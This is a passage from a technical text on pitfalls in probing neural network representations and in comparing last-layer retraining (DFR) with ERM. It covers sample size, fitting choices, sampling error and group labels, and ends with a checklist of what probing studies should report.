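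The probe may also have too few training examples. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the number of training sentences, probes still identified parts of speech well but became much worse at finding which word each word depends on grammatically, even though the representation hadn't changed. The skin-lesion experiment may have the same problem, because its validation set allows a reweighting set of only 240 photographs for 2,048 coordinates. A low final accuracy is inconclusive if accuracy was still rising when the examples ran out.

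### Changes in how the probe is fitted

The same features can look good or bad depending on how researchers fit the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of several ways of refitting it after ERM training.

| Data for the new last layer | Balancing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sample classes equally often | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Training data | Sample groups equally often | 76.5% | 56.1% |
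| Training data | Cut groups to equal size | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Held-out data | Sample groups equally often | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Held-out data | Cut groups to equal size | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the class-balanced refit does no better than the original last layer, which scored 74.9%. Someone who used only that refit would conclude that the network's features could not support a higher score, although another fit gains 18 points. The rows with equal-sized groups come from full DFR, so balancing does not explain the whole difference.

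Regularization and averaging each change DFR's results by a few points, and whitening can change an ordinary linear classifier's by more. The random seed can also change which layer scores higher. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. A comparison between networks should therefore use the same fitting procedure for each, choose its settings in the same way, and repeat the fit with different seeds and balanced samples.

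### Sampling error

Worst-group accuracy often depends on a small number of test examples. Suppose a probe classifies 90 of the 100 test examples in a group correctly. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

so the 95% interval is about ±6 percentage points, from 84% to 96%. Many reported differences are smaller. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, for instance, no balanced training method beat ERM by more than 1.7 points after the probe. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,500 test examples in the group.

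Published error margins often don't include how much a result would change with a different sample of test images. Kirichenko and colleagues report DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.9% ± 0.2, where the margin is the standard deviation over five runs and measures only variation in training and fitting.

Testing two probes on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard image affects both. If one probe is right and the other wrong on 6 of 100 images, the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy is about ±5 points. With separate test sets of 100 images each and accuracies near 90%, the interval would be about ±8 points.

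Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%. This bias is larger for a classifier that does equally well on every group than for one that does clearly worse on a single group, so it could make DFR look slightly worse compared with ERM.

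### Group labels that ERM never had

DFR uses group labels to balance the reweighting set and to choose the regularization strength, whereas ERM uses no group labels. DFR's improvement over ERM so depends both on the features in the representation and on the information that group labels add about which features to rely on.

DFR's use of group labels does not undermine the claim that the network encodes the bird, because the labels cannot add information to a frozen representation. But DFR's improvement over ERM does not show that ERM could have learned the better last layer from its own training data, or that DFR is a better training method than one without access to the same labels.

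Kirichenko and colleagues include a fairer comparison with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the group-labelled validation data to infer groups for the training examples.

| Dataset | DFR | Spread Spurious Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 69.9% |

With the same group labels, neither method is consistently better.

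### What a probing study should report

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Ivanova and colleagues add that the design of a probe should follow from the question it has to answer. Together with the errors above, this suggests that a sound study should report:

- the exact claim, including the network, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data;
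- the full fitting procedure, including regularization, preprocessing, balancing, the number of fits and whether the extractor had trained on the same examples;
- every label that the probe used and the original training did not;
- results for the same probe on an untrained network and, where relevant, on the pretrained network before fine-tuning;
- a control task suited to the data, or a description length;
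- accuracy and number of test examples for every group, with intervals that include sampling error;
- probe accuracy for increasing numbers of training examples, and a more flexible probe if the linear one fails;
- the effect of changing the suspected spurious feature in the input while keeping the core feature the same;
- an intervention on the original network, if the study claims that the network uses or ignores the feature.
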